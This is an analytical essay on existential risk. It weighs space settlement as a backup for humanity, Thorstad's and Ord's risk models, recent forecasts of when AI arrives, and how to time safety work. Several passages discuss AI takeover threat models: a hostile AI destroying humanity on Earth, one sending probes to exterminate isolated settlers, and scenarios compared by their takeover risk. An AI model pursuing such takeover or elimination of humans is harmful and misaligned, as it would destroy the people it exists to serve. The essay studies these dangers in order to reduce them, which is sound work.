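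The Moon would also be a worse backup than Mars. The six-month voyage to Mars would serve as a long quarantine, but someone could catch a disease on Earth and reach the Moon before feeling ill. Frequent deliveries would help people build a Moon base, but would also make it easier for them to keep depending on Earth. A base that makes satellites for customers on Earth would have little commercial reason to prepare to survive without those customers.

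### The time of perils

If existential risk is high, humanity may not last long enough to build a self-sufficient settlement. Advocates often reply that the danger is temporary. Sagan wrote of a "time of perils", when a civilisation can destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. Thorstad uses a simple model, based on earlier work by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, to show how much depends on whether the danger will pass.

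Let every century of human existence have the same value v, and let the risk of extinction be r in every century, including this one. Humanity gets the value of a century only if it survives it. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1 per cent it is worth 999.

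If a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks unchanged, it raises the chance of surviving this century by fr. Surviving is worth v/r, the value of this century plus everything expected after it, so the project is worth fr × v/r = fv. The level of risk cancels out because a higher risk gives the project more to prevent but shortens the expected future it saves. Halving the risk is worth half a century's value whether the risk is 20 per cent or 2 per cent.

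A lasting reduction is worth more. If a project cut the risk by a fraction f in every future century, it would add fv/((1 − f)r). When the risk is 20 per cent, a permanent cut of 10 per cent adds just over half a century, one of 90 per cent adds 45 centuries, and one of 99 per cent adds 495. So someone who thinks the risk is high and that reducing it is enormously valuable has to expect the risk to fall to a very low level and stay there.

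Thorstad also models a danger that passes. The risk is r for the first N centuries and then drops to a lower level s. Cutting only this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s.

The first part is the gain during the dangerous period, which cannot exceed v. The second is the gain from being more likely to reach the safe period, which can be very large. The table gives the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk during the dangerous period is 20 per cent.

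| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

*High risk, low reward*, a later version of Thorstad's paper, draws an analogy with two people who face a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. The first faces this risk only for a weekend and will probably live for decades if they survive, so they should put great effort into surviving. The second faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they would do better to enjoy the time they have.

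Settling space could shorten the dangerous period, but only if it happened soon and protected people from most of the danger. It might also make the future more valuable. If settlers spread out from Earth in every direction at a steady speed, the volume they occupied would grow with the cube of time, and the value of each century might grow with it. Even at 20 per cent risk per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth about 60 centuries instead of a tenth of one. Thorstad warns against relying on this, because the best forecasts show the human population shrinking, and the benefit is much smaller if expansion starts late.

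### Which dangers distance removes

Ord's estimates give a rough idea of how much protection a settlement could provide. He put the total existential risk over a century at one in six, and the risk from all natural dangers combined at 1 in 10,000. The table uses Thorstad's simple model. It assumes that Ord's figures hold for every future century and that settlement removes the listed dangers immediately and permanently. Each row includes the dangers in the rows above it.

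| Dangers removed | Remaining risk per century | Value of the future, in centuries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.67% | 5.00 |
| Natural dangers | 16.66% | 5.00 |
| Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage | 16.36% | 5.11 |
| Engineered pandemics | 13.02% | 6.68 |
| Hostile AI | 3.02% | 32.1 |

Distance almost certainly protects against natural dangers, since two planets are very unlikely to suffer an asteroid strike or a huge eruption in quick succession. But permanently removing these dangers adds less than half a year to the expected value of the future. This small gain is Thorstad's main reason for doubting that settlement could end the time of perils.

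Stoner objects that settlers would take war and environmental damage with them. Gottlieb accepts that settlers could fight a nuclear war on Mars, but replies that a war on one planet need not spread to the other. He is right, though these dangers make up little of Ord's estimate of total existential risk.

The strongest argument for settling far from Earth is protection from engineered pandemics. If a pathogen escaped from a laboratory by accident, Mars would probably be safe, because few ships would arrive and any infection would have six months to cause symptoms on the way. Thorstad doubts that distance would stop a deliberate attack, because people who could design a disease to kill everyone on Earth could probably also get it to other planets. Settlers could make this harder by inspecting all cargo, but they would have to live without any deliveries they turned away.

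Ord thinks distance would give almost no protection against two other dangers, hostile AI and vacuum collapse. In a passage from *The Precipice* that Rendall quotes, he describes these risks as "almost completely correlated" across planets. In a vacuum collapse, which is hypothetical, empty space would change to a more stable state, and the change would spread outward, destroying everything it reached. Ćirković considers the idea pure speculation, since physicists do not know whether space could collapse in this way.

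Rendall accepts Ord's view of vacuum collapse but not of AI. An AI that spread by sending messages or software would need someone to receive them, and some settlers would refuse to listen. People might leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to preserve humanity, and then deliberately cut off contact. Rendall thinks that if there were ten settlements in the solar system, there is a reasonable chance that at least one would successfully isolate itself. Only a few would have to survive for humanity to have a long future.

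One reader objected that the AI could send machines instead of messages. A probe is much easier to send than a colony, a spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years, and a settlement there would be much more fragile than Earth. Rendall replied that an AI would need strange motives to hunt down hermits, and that defenders might see the attack coming. But as the reader pointed out, an AI that killed everyone on Earth for the planet's raw materials would have the same reason to go to Pluto. It would also have Earth's industry to prepare with.

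Two of Rendall's ways to escape seem especially weak. He suggests that some settlements might give up modern technology, but nobody could do that on a world without breathable air. He also suggests that settlers might protect themselves with a superintelligence of their own. They could rely on it only if they knew how to build one that would keep protecting them, and people on Earth could use that knowledge too.

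Settlements around other stars would be safer. Thorstad cites Ćirković's point that if nothing can travel faster than light, a civilisation spread over many light years could have years to prepare for a catastrophe that started elsewhere. Thorstad replies that such a civilisation is many millennia away. At a risk of one in six per century, humanity would have about a 16 per cent chance of surviving even one millennium. If Ord is right about AI, a settlement on Mars adds less than two centuries to the value of the future in the table, even if everything else goes well.

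### Dangers that settlement might create

Deudney and the philosopher Émile Torres think settling space would make humanity less safe. In *Dark Skies*, Deudney calls it "extremely imprudent" to treat space colonisation as a hedge against catastrophe, and describes six ways colonisation could cause a catastrophe. The table lists each with the reply from Gottlieb's 2023 chapter.

| Danger | How settlement might cause it | Gottlieb's reply |
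|---|---|---|
| War | It creates new opportunities for violent conflict. | This may be a real problem, but the question is whether it is worse than staying on Earth. |
| Worse natural dangers | People who can push asteroids away from the Earth can also push them toward it. | Defences spread across the solar system could reach more asteroids, sooner. |
| Fewer restraints | Settlers might drop limits on dangerous technologies such as superintelligence. | They would know that distance does not protect them from it, and people will probably build it by then anyway. |
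| Tyranny | Settlements might make totalitarian rule more likely. | Harsh conditions will limit freedom, but the Earth may be the wrong standard to judge by. |
| Strangers | Settlers might become so different that they no longer see other people as their own kind. | Implants and other technologies may change people on Earth just as much. |
| Unforeseen hazards | The new technologies might have dangers nobody has thought of. | This is likely, but the settlers' lives could still be worth living. |

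Gottlieb's reply about asteroids is less convincing than it looks. If the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid is 1 in 100 million a year, perfect defences would prevent one extinction in a million centuries. They would do more harm than good if they increased the yearly risk of someone destroying the world on purpose by even slightly more than that. According to Thorstad, Ord opposes research on deflecting asteroids for a similar reason. The reply about tyranny is also weak, because a permanent tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe.

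Torres argues, in Ćirković's summary, that settling space would lead to endless conflict and suffering on an enormous scale. Settlers would evolve into many species with different bodies, cultures and religions. They would live too far apart for any government to keep the peace, and would always have reason to fear one another. As some support for the claim about government, Gottlieb cites one analyst's estimate, based on past empires, that a state can control a place only if a message can get there within about three months and an army within about six. Mars meets both conditions, but a message to the nearest star would take more than four years.

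One of Ćirković's answers is that aggression is a product of natural selection and would fade in descendants who no longer evolved that way, such as minds running on computers. This doesn't address the fear that Torres describes, since peaceful people may still strike first if they think others are about to attack them.

His answer about distance is better. A war between stars would be very slow and expensive, defenders would have a huge advantage, and anyone who wanted resources could take them from billions of undefended stars instead. He also rejects Torres's suggestion that future weapons might destroy whole galaxies. He calculates that scattering the Milky Way's stars would take more energy than converting 3,000 Suns entirely into energy would release. Rendall adds that societies with little contact, such as Bolivia and Bhutan, have little to fight about.

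These points apply much less to the Moon and Mars, which people would settle first. Deudney warns that lasers and energy beams might be able to strike across the inner solar system about as quickly as missiles now cross the Earth. He compares the settlements to "the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs". Ćirković replies that a colony on Mars is not inherently more likely to lead to new species or deadly conflict than life on Earth. He may be right about new species, but colonies have fought for independence before. A government on Earth could send an army to Mars and would have a reason to keep control of a colony there. The danger of war could therefore be greatest during the first century or two of settlement, before the colonies could do much to protect humanity.

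Ćirković also argues that Torres's reasoning would apply to Earth. People here will probably become more diverse too, and their enemies are much closer, so anyone who thinks that diversity leads to war should want to suppress it on Earth. He finds that repugnant, and blames the worst atrocities in history on attempts to impose uniformity. But Torres could accept diversity on Earth, where governments can limit conflict, and still object to it in places that nobody can govern.

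One of Rendall's readers raised a different problem, that if a technology could destroy life everywhere, only one settlement would have to build it. If each settlement had a 1 per cent chance per century of doing so, the chance that at least one of ten would do so in a century would be 9.6 per cent. Settlement therefore reduces the risk from disasters confined to one world but increases the risk from those that spread to all of them. Which effect is larger depends on whether such technologies are possible, which nobody knows.

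Even a peaceful expansion could involve much suffering. Gottlieb describes a future in which 10 billion people live on Earth much as they do now, while 2 billion on Venus have chronic breathing problems and 500,000 on Mars have diseased muscles and bones. He thinks this could still be better than leaving the planets empty, if the settlers' lives were worth living. Someone who gives much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness would disagree, and might oppose settlement even if it made extinction less likely.

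### Cost and delay

Getting equipment into space has become much cheaper. Gottlieb reports that the Space Shuttle cost $54,500 per kilogram to low orbit, that SpaceX's Falcon 9 cut that cost by a factor of 20, and that the company is aiming for $10 per kilogram with its new rocket, Starship. If a colony of 5,000 people needed 100 tonnes of equipment each, lifting it all into low orbit would cost about $27 trillion at the Shuttle's price, $1.4 trillion at the Falcon 9's and $5 billion at the target price. These figures exclude the cost of the equipment and of getting it to Mars. A refuge for 5,000 people on Earth would need no rockets, and its occupants could go outside once the danger had passed.

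Money for settling space might not come out of the budget for other work on survival. Ord thinks settling space is so inspiring that it would attract money people would not otherwise spend on survival, and could even increase the total. SpaceX is some evidence for this, since Musk says most of its revenue comes from selling satellite internet access. If investors pay for a Mars colony because they expect a profit or find it exciting, it takes little away from work on pandemics or AI. But a government that paid for one out of its disaster budget would have to compare it with the alternatives.

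Gottlieb thinks a colony would be more useful than measures on Earth, and cites Beckstead's doubts about refuges to support this. But many of those doubts apply to Mars too. After almost any disaster that spared part of humanity, survivors on Earth would have air, soil and abandoned equipment, so they would be better placed to rebuild than people on Mars. A colony makes a decisive difference only if a disaster kills everyone on Earth, including people in shelters and on remote islands, but doesn't reach Mars.

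Suppose that disasters a Mars colony would escape account for a tenth of existential risk, that the total risk is still one in six per century when the colony becomes self-sufficient, and that the colony has Gottlieb's 30 per cent chance of success. The colony would then lower existential risk by half a percentage point per century. Shelters that cut Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics by a tenth would lower it by a third of a percentage point. On these assumptions, a colony would lower risk slightly more per century once it exists, but it could hardly exist before the 2130s, while people could build shelters within years. If disasters that Mars would escape made up only a hundredth of existential risk, the colony would lower the total by 0.05 percentage points.

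The long delay is also a reason to start the cheapest work early. Researchers can study whether mammals reproduce normally in low gravity, and test sealed habitats that grow their own food, long before anyone pays for a city. Ćirković notes that some technology for refuges on Earth would also help settle the solar system. A habitat that could support people for years without supplies would be valuable in a pandemic, whether or not it was ever used on Mars.

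## Planning when the date of danger is unknown

A remedy that takes decades to build is useful only if the danger takes at least as long to arrive. The date hardly affects planning for asteroids, because a strike is about as likely in one century as in the next. AI is harder to plan for, because many forecasters expect it to transform the world within a few years or a few decades, and the best use of effort today depends on which timeline is right.

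Planning only for the most likely date is a mistake, as Ord shows in his March 2026 essay for Forethought. He uses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo estimated when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27 per cent chance that it would happen by then. His median was 2030, and he left a 10 per cent chance that it would take more than about 25 years. He gave a 28 per cent chance to the current American presidential term, 35 per cent to the next, 13 per cent to the one after, and 24 per cent to all later terms. A government that prepared only for the most likely term would therefore have a 65 per cent chance of preparing for the wrong one.

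### How far the forecasts differ

Forecasters also disagree about what they are forecasting. The table compares Ord's estimate with those of the AI Futures Project, to which Kokotajlo belongs, and of a panel of experts and skilled forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The project's figures come from its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports the panel's figures.

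| Forecaster | What AI has to be able to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Write software so well that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the job | Median of mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Do research so well that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027 |
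| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 per cent chance before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, April to May 2026 | Outperform the top tenth of experts at 90 per cent of non-physical work, for at most five times what a person costs | Median of 2050 |
| Ord, March 2026 | Take over the world if its goals were wrong, while doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median of 2038, with an 80 per cent interval from 3 to 100 years |

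Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from different definitions. An AI could take over all the research at an AI company before it was good enough or cheap enough to replace most lawyers and accountants. But much of the disagreement is real, since the AI Futures Project thinks there is a substantial chance that AI will be able to automate all office work before 2028. The group's November figures are also conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down, while the panel's median is conditional on the milestone coming before 2100. Lee criticises another recent prediction, the *State of AI Report*'s "AGI 2027", for not defining artificial general intelligence (AGI), which makes the prediction hard to score a year later.

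A planner who adopted one group's date would also have had to change it several times. A few years ago, Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone was 2027, and he later pushed it back. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become slightly earlier and that they were somewhat more confident. At that point Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, saw an even chance that AI able to replace human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. Less than three months later, the whole group thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

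The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the company's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from using AI to do the research. From this, Lifland and colleagues infer that AI had raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its historical level. Even under Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4 per cent.

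They then projected the trend forward in several ways, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028 for AI that could replace human researchers. Their main model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

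This is a good reason to give early dates more weight, but not to be certain of one. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment covers only one company. Some of its figures come from informal staff polls, in which users of the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warn that their modelling may contain errors. They had to revise their August forecasts sharply by November, so they may have to revise them again.

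Recent AI progress is also a reason not to rely on the most distant dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. This gives a planner some reason to discount the panel's median of 2050, although 18 months is a short test and forecasters who were right about one period may be wrong about the next.

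### Choosing a convenient date, or waiting for a better one

Ord thinks a wide range of dates invites two mistakes. One is to use the uncertainty as an excuse to believe whichever credible date is most convenient. He compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also think it might not erupt. A minister who picks 2045 because it falls after the next few elections makes the same mistake.

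The other is to wait until the experts agree. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until AI is already changing the world, when governments will have time only for the bluntest responses. The events of November partly support him. METR's report gave outsiders some warning, but much of the evidence had been inside a private company. METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. If the November forecasts are right, the warning came about a year ahead. That is long enough to pass an emergency law or tighten security at a laboratory, but not to train a generation of researchers. Waiting is reasonable only for work that can be finished within the likely warning time.

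### What to do early and what to leave until later

Some work is more valuable when done later. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) describes people as nearsighted about the future, since they see a danger more clearly as it approaches. Someone might spend ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe and then find that another danger was more serious, that government policy mattered more than technical research, or that other scientists would have solved the problem anyway. She could have achieved more by waiting until she knew what was needed. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

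Ord also described three kinds of work that are worth more when done early. Course-setting means checking whether a community has the right aims and changing them if it doesn't, which saves more effort the sooner it happens. Self-improvement covers lasting gains in ability, such as a student's degree or a better-run organisation, and people who make these gains sooner can use them for longer. Growth turns a little work now into much more later. Money invested at ordinary rates might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, and he thought an hour spent recruiting people to a young movement could lead to a hundred hours of work by others. He warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

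Finally, some work has to be done in order. Builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper until they have finished the ninth, and adding more builders barely helps. If making AI safe requires a long series of discoveries, each depending on the one before, researchers may need to start well in advance. Ord was least sure of this reason, because the examples he knew from business suggested starting only a couple of years early.

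When he wrote, the median date by which experts gave AI an even chance of roughly matching humans was 2040 in a survey of 174 experts, and 2050 among leading AI researchers. Because that left 25 to 35 years, he recommended concentrating on course-setting, self-improvement and growth for the next decade, then doing more research on specific dangers. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether a danger was real or give the field academic credibility. That decade has passed, and his current median of 2038 is about 12 years away, so by his own reasoning the balance should already have moved somewhat toward direct work. It should have moved much further if the AI Futures Project's dates are right.

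An unknown date doesn't rule out work on growth. Suppose an hour of recruiting leads to ten hours of research later, but is wasted if AI arrives first. If an hour of research is worth the same whenever people do it, recruiting is better than doing research now as long as it has more than a 10 per cent chance of producing that research in time. But an hour of research later is probably not worth the same as an hour now, because many more people may be working on the problem by then.

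### Who can prepare for an early arrival

If AI arrives soon, only people already working can help to prepare for it, whereas people who are now children can also help if it arrives late. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that this makes present effort especially valuable in the early case, even if that case is unlikely.

His argument assumes that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total effort adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. One more year of work therefore adds half as much if the total is twice as large. Suppose that safety research will receive 100 years of researchers' time if AI arrives early and 1,000 if it arrives late. An extra year is ten times as likely to make the difference in the early case. Even if the late case is five times as probable, a year of work aimed at the early one does twice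 as much good.

Cotton-Barratt compared AI that arrived within 20 years, or by about 2035, with AI that arrived in the 50 years after that. Writing S for the soon case and L for the later one, he gave the relative value of extra work as

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S).

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant work done now is likely to be, and r is the total work people will have done by the time they need a solution. He collected estimates of each ratio from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which makes work on the soon case about 3.3 times as valuable.

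This formula assumes that work done today has no effect on how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt therefore tried the opposite assumption, that early work attracts more work and the total keeps growing exponentially. The relative value then depends on the probabilities and on h, the work done so far:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S).

With a median of 3 for the second ratio, the result is about 0.66, so work on the later case is about 1.5 times as valuable. He thought the truth lay somewhere in between and concluded that the two kinds of work were of similar value. He also tentatively concluded that people were doing too little work on the soon case.

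The inputs varied so much that the medians are only a rough guide. The first formula gives 0.12 with the lowest estimate of every ratio and 153 with the highest. But the main point doesn't depend on exact numbers. The median estimate of 0.22 implies that AI had only an 18 per cent chance of coming by 2035, assuming it came in one of the two periods. If the AI Futures Project is now right, a field that had planned only for the likelier period would have prepared for the wrong one.

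Cotton-Barratt also suspected that people avoid working on early dates because they hate to look silly. If someone prepares for a danger with a 1 per cent chance of arriving soon, the work will look wasted 99 times out of 100. Ord worries that if 2027 passes quietly, people may dismiss everyone who warned about AI, because many heard of *AI 2027* as a firm prediction, although it illustrated what an early arrival could be like. People who work on early dates can reduce this risk by publishing the probability they give to each date instead of a single year.

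### How much of its value a slow project keeps

When Ord started writing *The Precipice*, he wondered whether AGI was too close for a book to be worthwhile. Afterwards he thought there was no time for another one. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. He allows about five years for a book to have real influence, including time to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for people to read it. He forecasts a 1 in 5 chance that AI transforms the world within those five years. If the book is useless in that case and keeps its full value otherwise, its expected value is 80 per cent of what it would be with unlimited time.

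The same calculation works for any project that delivers its whole benefit at once. If V is the project's value when it finishes in time, its expected value is V multiplied by the chance that AI has not arrived before it finishes. The table applies this to Ord's forecast. The last column shows how valuable the project would have to be, compared with one that delivers its benefit immediately, to be worth choosing.

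| Time until the project pays off | Chance that AI arrives first | Value kept | How good it must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 10% | 90% | 1.1 times as good |
| 5 years | 20% | 80% | 1.25 times as good |
| 12 years, in 2038 | 50% | 50% | Twice as good |
| 100 years | 90% | 10% | Ten times as good |

A project that finishes at Ord's median date therefore keeps half its value. It can still be the best choice despite that large loss, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next best. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that AI comes first. A city on Mars that could not be self-sufficient before the 2130s would keep less than a tenth of its value.

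The loss is greater for projects whose benefits build up gradually. A new university department that opens a year before AI transforms the world was technically set up in time, but it will have trained hardly anyone. For such projects, the table gives an upper limit.

People who expect AI sooner should discount slow projects more heavily. Under Kokotajlo's March forecast, a five-year project keeps less than half its value. Under the November forecasts, it keeps at most 35 to 65 per cent, and probably less, because AI could also arrive between 2028 and the end of the project. Someone who accepts these forecasts should write the book only if it would be at least two or three times as good as anything they could finish this year.

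Ord adds that working on AI now has a separate advantage, because fewer people are doing it than will be later. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. So a researcher who could do useful safety work today shouldn't choose a five-year project just because it keeps 80 per cent of its value.

The world would also be very different if AI arrived late. Nine years before Ord wrote, there were no large language models, the AI behind today's chatbots. By 2035, he suggests, the leading companies might have gone bankrupt, China might have invaded Taiwan and cut off the West's main source of chips, and American limits on chip exports might have led China to build a strong chip industry. Unemployment might also have made the public much more willing to regulate AI. He therefore wants some people to work on policies that have no chance today, and fewer to tailor their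 plans to whoever is now in charge. Plans that depend on a particular president or company become less useful over time, even if AI doesn't arrive.

### Hedging toward an early date

Cotton-Barratt's assumption about effort can show when the hedging Ord recommends becomes a bet, with people preparing only for an early date. Suppose people working today have 10 units of effort to divide between a plan for AI arriving early and a different plan for it arriving late. There is a 20 per cent chance that AI arrives early, and each doubling of the effort on a plan adds the same amount to its chance of success.

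If nobody else will ever help, the best division matches the probabilities, with 2 units for the early plan and 8 for the late one. If future people will add F units to the late plan, the early plan should get 0.2 × (10 + F) of today's units, up to the full 10.

| Units added later by others | Today's units for the early plan | Today's units for the late plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 |
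| 20 | 6 | 4 |
| 40 or more | 10 | 0 |

Today's workers should hedge if 10 or 20 units are on the way, but if 40 are, they should put everything into the early plan, even though it has only a 20 per cent chance of being the one that matters. Humanity's portfolio over time would still cover both dates, because other people would prepare for the late one.

This reasoning relies on a later effort that may never come. Future researchers have to learn the subject from someone, and future institutions need founders. If today's workers all abandon the late plan, they may reduce the help they are counting on. Some parts of the plan may also have to start now because they have to be done in order. Ord suspects that specialists in AI risk are already neglecting projects that take five years or more, though he can't be sure without a full picture of what they are working on.

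One reader, replying to the Forethought essay on the EA Forum, argues for a stronger emphasis on early dates. The reader expects work aimed at an early arrival to remain useful if AI comes late, but thinks work aimed at a late arrival is less useful if AI comes early. In the model, if half of the effort on the early plan also counts toward the late one, and nobody else will help, the early plan should get 4 units instead of 2. Research on today's AI systems may well carry over to the late plan. A campaign telling the public to expect disaster by 2028 probably would not, and could make it harder to prepare for a late arrival.

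### Comparing 2027, 2035 and 2045

The usual argument for focusing on early dates is that fewer people will have worked on the problem by then and the danger of an AI takeover will be greater. People who work on AI safety also have unusual influence now, because many of them work at or with the leading companies. They might lose that influence if a government took over AI development or if China took the lead.

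In a Forethought research note, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill raise several considerations against this. The note is about leverage, meaning how much a given effort changes the outcome if a particular scenario comes about. It compares scenarios in which machines take over all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Later dates allow more time for money, knowledge and the number of researchers to grow. If the movement working on these problems keeps growing by 10 to 25 per cent a year, it will be about two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. Once machines do all AI research, AI would also probably improve more slowly in the later scenarios, which would give institutions more time to react.

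The note also covers how good the future would be if humanity avoided a takeover. Preventing a takeover achieves little if a dictator or an engineered pandemic then ruins the future. Taylor and MacAskill each estimated humanity's chance of passing each of four further tests, assuming it had avoided a takeover and passed the tests before it. "Good enough values" means that the people in power would reach good values if they reflected properly. The last test is whether they do reflect properly and whether groups with different values cooperate.

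| Test | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| No tiny group controls nearly everything | 76 / 80 / 75% | 80.1 / 86.5 / 80.1% |
| No other lasting catastrophe | 97 / 96 / 95% | 98.5 / 97 / 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57 / 65 / 55% | 16 / 19.5 / 13.7% |
| They reflect and cooperate well | 50 / 55 / 40% | 34.5 / 41.6 / 40.1% |
| Published overall value | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

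The overall value is the product of the four chances, on a scale where 1 is close to the best possible future. Both authors rate 2035 highest. Taylor's figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the published 0.14, but 2035 still comes out best. Both think an early arrival makes it more likely that a few people seize power, while a late one gives authoritarian governments, especially China's, more influence over the future.

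Dividing the values for 2035 by those for 2027 gives a break-even ratio of about 1.3 for Taylor and 1.5 for MacAskill. If someone could lower the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario, the 2027 scenario would offer higher leverage only if they could lower the risk there by more than about 1.3 points on Taylor's values, or 1.5 on MacAskill's.

Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers and policymakers could plausibly do this, since skilled people would be scarce in 2027. They are less convinced that funders could, because few projects could make good use of tens of billions of dollars so quickly. By 2035, funders might be able to pay for large numbers of AI researchers about as capable as human ones and still under human control. Taylor and MacAskill give different advice to people who want to improve a future without a takeover, for example by preventing coups.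 They tentatively suggest focusing on dates more than ten years away, when humanity is more likely to have survived the arrival of AI.

All these inputs are guesses, and the authors call many of them "illegible". They began by expecting the latest date to give the best future, and say they could have ranked 2027 first if they had used a slightly different model or done the same exercise on another day. If Taylor had put the chance of good reflection and cooperation in 2035 at 42 per cent instead of 55, her estimates would no longer favour 2035 over 2027. The authors reached similar ratios, but this is only weak confirmation, because they discussed the question together and still differed by a factor of more than three on how likely it was that people with good enough values would hold power.

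The ratios also leave out how likely each scenario is. If a person thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, the break-even ratios double to about 2.6 and 3.1. If they think 2027 is three times as likely, the ratios fall to about 0.4 and 0.5, and even most funders should probably concentrate on the early date. The leverage estimates differ by less than a factor of two, so a person's forecast and skills should usually matter more.

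### Changing the date

Unlike the mayor waiting for the volcano, people can affect when AI arrives. The November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Lifland and colleagues published them partly to argue for one. They want the whole industry to pause or pace its work, and ideally an international agreement to follow, because they think companies are not on track to make such AI researchers safe. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. METR was then partway through the study that found Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed.

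A slowdown would make slow projects more valuable. If governments delayed AI's arrival by three years, whatever its original date, Ord's five-year book would be too late only if AI had been due within two years. On his forecast, the book would then keep more than 90 per cent of its value instead of 80 per cent. A slowdown would also make forecasts harder to judge. If companies slow down because of a warning about 2027 and nothing happens that year, those who gave it may look foolish even if they were right about what would have happened without the slowdown.

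Delay also carries risks. Taylor and MacAskill think that the years before superintelligence may carry an unusually high risk of war and engineered pandemics, and both give humanity a slightly lower chance of avoiding such catastrophes in the scenarios where superintelligence arrives later. A pause that moved AI's arrival from 2027 to 2035 would also not bring all the advantages of their 2035 scenario. They expect slower progress after a late arrival partly because a late date would suggest that AI is difficult to improve. A pause would not make AI harder to improve, so progress could be just as sudden when work resumed. The benefit of a pause would depend on how people used the extra eight years.

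## Whether safeguards fail together

Spreading effort across places, remedies or dates helps only against dangers that would leave at least one of them intact. Suppose humanity lives on two worlds, each with a 10 per cent risk of destruction per century. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing both in the same century is 10 per cent of 10 per cent, or 1 per cent. But if nine of the ten percentage points come from dangers that would strike both worlds at once, the chance is about 9 per cent, and the second world adds very little safety.

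The same calculation works for any number of worlds. Let s be the chance of a disaster that destroys them all, and q the chance that a given world has a fatal disaster of its own if no shared one occurs. The chance of losing all n worlds is then s + (1 − s)qⁿ. In the table, each world's total risk is always 10 per cent, and only the shared part of that risk varies.

| Shared part of the 10 per cent risk | Chance of losing both of two worlds | Chance of losing all of ten worlds |
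|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 point | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| 5 points | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 9 points | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| All 10 points | 10% | 10% |

Extra worlds reduce only the second part of the formula, so the risk can never fall below s, the shared risk. With ten worlds, one percentage point of shared risk makes total loss about 100 million times more likely than if the risks were independent. A civilisation with several backups should therefore worry more about a small danger common to all of them than about building another.

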